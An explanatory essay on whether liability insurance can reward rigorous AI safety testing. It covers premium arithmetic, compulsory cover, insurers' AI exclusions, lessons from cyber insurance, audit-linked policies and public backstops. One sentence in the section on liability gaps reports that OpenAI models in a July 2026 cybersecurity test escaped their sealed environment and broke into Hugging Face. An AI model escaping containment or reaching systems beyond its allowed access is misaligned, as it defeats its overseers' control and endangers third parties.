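| Passed the weak test | 28% | $3.54 million |
| Passed the rigorous test | 8% | $1.74 million |

Passing a rigorous test instead of a weak one saves the developer $1.8 million a year in premiums. If the rigorous test costs $1 million more, the saving more than covers the extra cost. But the saving depends on how much the insurer might have to pay out. If potential claims are $50 million, the saving falls to $0.9 million, which is less than the extra cost.

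A developer that knows its system is unsafe would still prefer the weak test at these prices, because it would probably fail the rigorous one, and an insurer that learned of the failure would charge about $8.9 million. But as developers with safe systems move to the rigorous test, a larger share of weak passes comes from unsafe systems, and the insurer can raise the premium for a weak pass towards $10 million. A regulator that must accept both tests equally has to keep accepting weak passes.

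Equal acceptance can also distort insurance premiums. Suppose a pass on either test gave the developer a legal defence that defeated 80% of claims. The two premiums would fall to about $0.71 million and $0.35 million, so the rigorous test would save less than $0.4 million a year. The insurer would have good reason to give a large discount for the weak test, because a pass would defeat most claims even though it would not make the system any safer.

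Insurance can also make developers less careful because someone else pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect. An insurer can monitor the client, refuse cover to companies with poor safeguards, or make the client pay the first part of every loss. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already push companies to fix faults that hurt customers.

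### The case for compulsory cover

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that frontier developers carry liability insurance instead of relying on IVOs that they choose and pay. Like an IVO, an insurer can lose clients by being too strict, but it also has to pay claims if it is too lenient. Because it can lose money for as long as the policy runs, it has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or hire the IVO itself.

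Weil wants the cover to be compulsory because a developer has little reason to insure against damages that would bankrupt it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. The developer would keep its legal liability and bear part of each loss. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

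The main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, which is often untrue of frontier AI. American car insurers also fund an institute that rates cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Both are favorable examples, and Weil accepts that putting an insurer's money at risk isn't enough by itself. Life insurers sought lenient credit ratings when those ratings lowered their capital requirements, so whether an insurer wants accurate evidence depends on what else it gains from that evidence.

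Weil also says the government could run this scheme without expertise in AI. That seems too optimistic, because officials would have to decide how much cover a developer needs and how much capital its insurer must hold. Both depend on how much damage a model could do.

### Safety research that no single developer would fund

An insurer with many clients may invest in safety knowledge that none of them would pay for alone. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their safety, while a company that insures the whole street does. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, says that in Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in 1752, insurers encouraged brick construction and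 better firefighting equipment.

For AI, suppose a research project costs $3 million and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by $1 million. No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $5 million. If five insurers covered one developer each, none of them would fund it alone either. Trout therefore favours one specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders.

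Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can assess safety. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and accredit operator training. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the period gave a figure of once in 20,000. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, but did the research before joining and without its funding.

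### Insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered AI losses without having priced them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The other two each remove part of that cover.

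More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use (Phillips, 2026, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*). State officials had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover because of an accusation alone. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

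Insurance policies that are silent on AI or exclude it give no one a reason to buy better evidence. Under a silent policy, Alder and Birch pay the same premium because the insurer never asks about their AI. Under an exclusion, neither can get cover for it. Alder's $1 million audit earns no discount in either case.

CSIS finds that insurers exclude AI partly because they can't see which models their clients run, how the clients control them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants reached a similar conclusion and found that insurers collect little data on AI use when they write a policy. CSIS's preferred remedy is for governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, funded the CSIS analysis, but the survey independently supports its explanation of why insurers exclude AI.

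CSIS answers Weil by pointing out that IVOs would hold public licences and that state bills would bar their staff from owning shares in clients. Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates from the regulator, and they still reported false readings. CSIS has a better argument for combining IVOs with insurance: an insurer that relies on an IVO's report has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to ignore reports from lenient IVOs.

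### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Insurers responded similarly to hacking and data breaches. They excluded these losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber policies, which took about 20 years to grow from a niche product in the late 1990s into a major line of business. CSIS concludes that over this period the industry never built the tools to verify clients' security properly, so it priced the risk without doing much to reduce it.

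CSIS draws on a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

The record has improved lately. Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires but now scan clients' systems continuously. They have also agreed to require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' worries with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

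Cyber insurance was profitable even when insurers couldn't judge individual clients well, because size and industry predict losses fairly well across a large group. Trout argues that crude premiums based on such factors still discourage excessive risk, since a company pays more as it does more. But they don't reward rigorous evidence, because two developers of the same size would pay the same premium whatever their audits found. An insurer could earn a steady profit that way for years.

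### Cover that depends on an audit

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, ties insurance to safety evidence. At launch, it combined a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability cover for vendors and their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps a company fix gaps, then runs technical tests before an audit of the evidence. CSIS reports that cover requires certification with quarterly outside evaluations and goes up to $50 million per client.

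The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy based on the standard, after testing with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Nobody seems to have published how many unsafe agents would have passed those simulations, or whether certified agents cause fewer losses. At AIUC's $50 million limit, the rigorous test in the earlier example would cost more than it saved.

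AIUC's incentives depend on who pays the claims. ElevenLabs says certification allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite the policy, which suggests that other companies carry at least some of the risk. If AIUC earned money from each certificate and policy while others paid for the losses, its incentives would be closer to an IVO's than to those of Weil's insurer. The client also chooses its auditor from firms AIUC has accredited and decides which agent to submit.

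For some AI products, the reinsurer Munich Re uses a simpler arrangement in which it and the client agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. Munich Re has also evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. The arrangement works well for faults that a client can count, but much less well for the risk that a model helps a stranger commit a crime.

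Another insurer, AXA XL, sells an extension that covers companies developing or deploying their own generative models but not those that only use services such as ChatGPT. CSIS thinks such products are easier to underwrite when the client controls the model, because the insurer can check how the client built and tested it. Most small businesses use someone else's model, so they would need the developer to share its evidence with their insurer.

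### Losses that a premium leaves out

Some losses exceed any insurer's capital. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage would have an expected loss of $100 million a year. But an insurer with $1 billion in capital can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss would be only $1 million a year. A test that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer.

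The cover available today is even smaller. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. One fault in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer can't assume that most clients will be free of claims when one has a loss.

Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, but expects the same precautions to reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. That is plausible for security and containment but less convincing for tests, since an insurer that mostly pays for chatbot errors will give discounts for evidence about chatbot errors.

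Insurers have few past AI claims to learn from. Losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any loss history, and that they could charge more for AI systems that are hard to evaluate. The higher price would give developers a reason to produce better evidence, if the insurer can recognise it.

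Before anyone makes a claim, insurers could also study what AI agents do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) used 1,000 records of AI agents working on software tasks. Using those records to choose controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The study used labelled records instead of paid claims, so it doesn't show how well the method would set real premiums.

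**Liability law does not cover some harms.** An insurer pays only what its client legally owes. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the last 12 months of fees, which moves much of the risk to customers. Near misses may cost the developer nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but they did no substantial harm. Weil suggests punitive damages so that a near-catastrophe would still lead to a claim.

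Insurers can also find it cheaper to defeat claims than to prevent harm. Trout describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written record could help prove negligence. An insurer with the same concern might prefer a vague AI audit to a candid one. Trout recommends disclosure rules, and liability without proof of negligence for certain catastrophes. Under that liability rule, a candid audit would no longer give plaintiffs evidence of negligence to use.

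**Developers can shop for an undemanding insurer.** If an insurer charged $2 million for a weak pass in the first example, it would lose about $1.5 million a year on average. But each client would make a claim only about once every 28 years, so the insurer could attract business and look profitable for a long time. A developer can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. A captive satisfies an insurance requirement without providing an independent check on the developer's evidence.

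### What public backstops and minimum rules would change

Trout therefore proposes a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, bars pure captives and encourages developers to form a single specialised mutual insurer. No rival could then win clients by asking for less evidence. But the developers would own the insurer that assesses them. Trout argues that no single developer would control the board, but that wouldn't help if all of them wanted easier tests.

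A public backstop could make more money available for victims. Under American nuclear law, each reactor operator buys private cover, all operators contribute if an accident exceeds it, and the government provides a backstop to both layers. CSIS cites an AI version with roughly $500 million of private cover per developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The pool would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes for a similar scheme. But if every developer paid the same share after a disaster, a developer with a rigorous audit would get no discount on that part of the cost.

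A free government guarantee would be worse, since premiums would no longer reflect the largest losses. Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge large developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. That would restore the discount for rigour, but officials would have to judge the evidence themselves, which insurance was supposed to spare them. Catastrophe bonds would leave more of that judgement to investors, who lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

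Some cheaper rules would help insurers price evidence whether or not cover became compulsory. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents. Reporting would be voluntary for minor incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS also wants insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's began to require for cyber risks in 2019. Insurers could then compare incidents with the tests each system had passed and learn which tests justify a discount.
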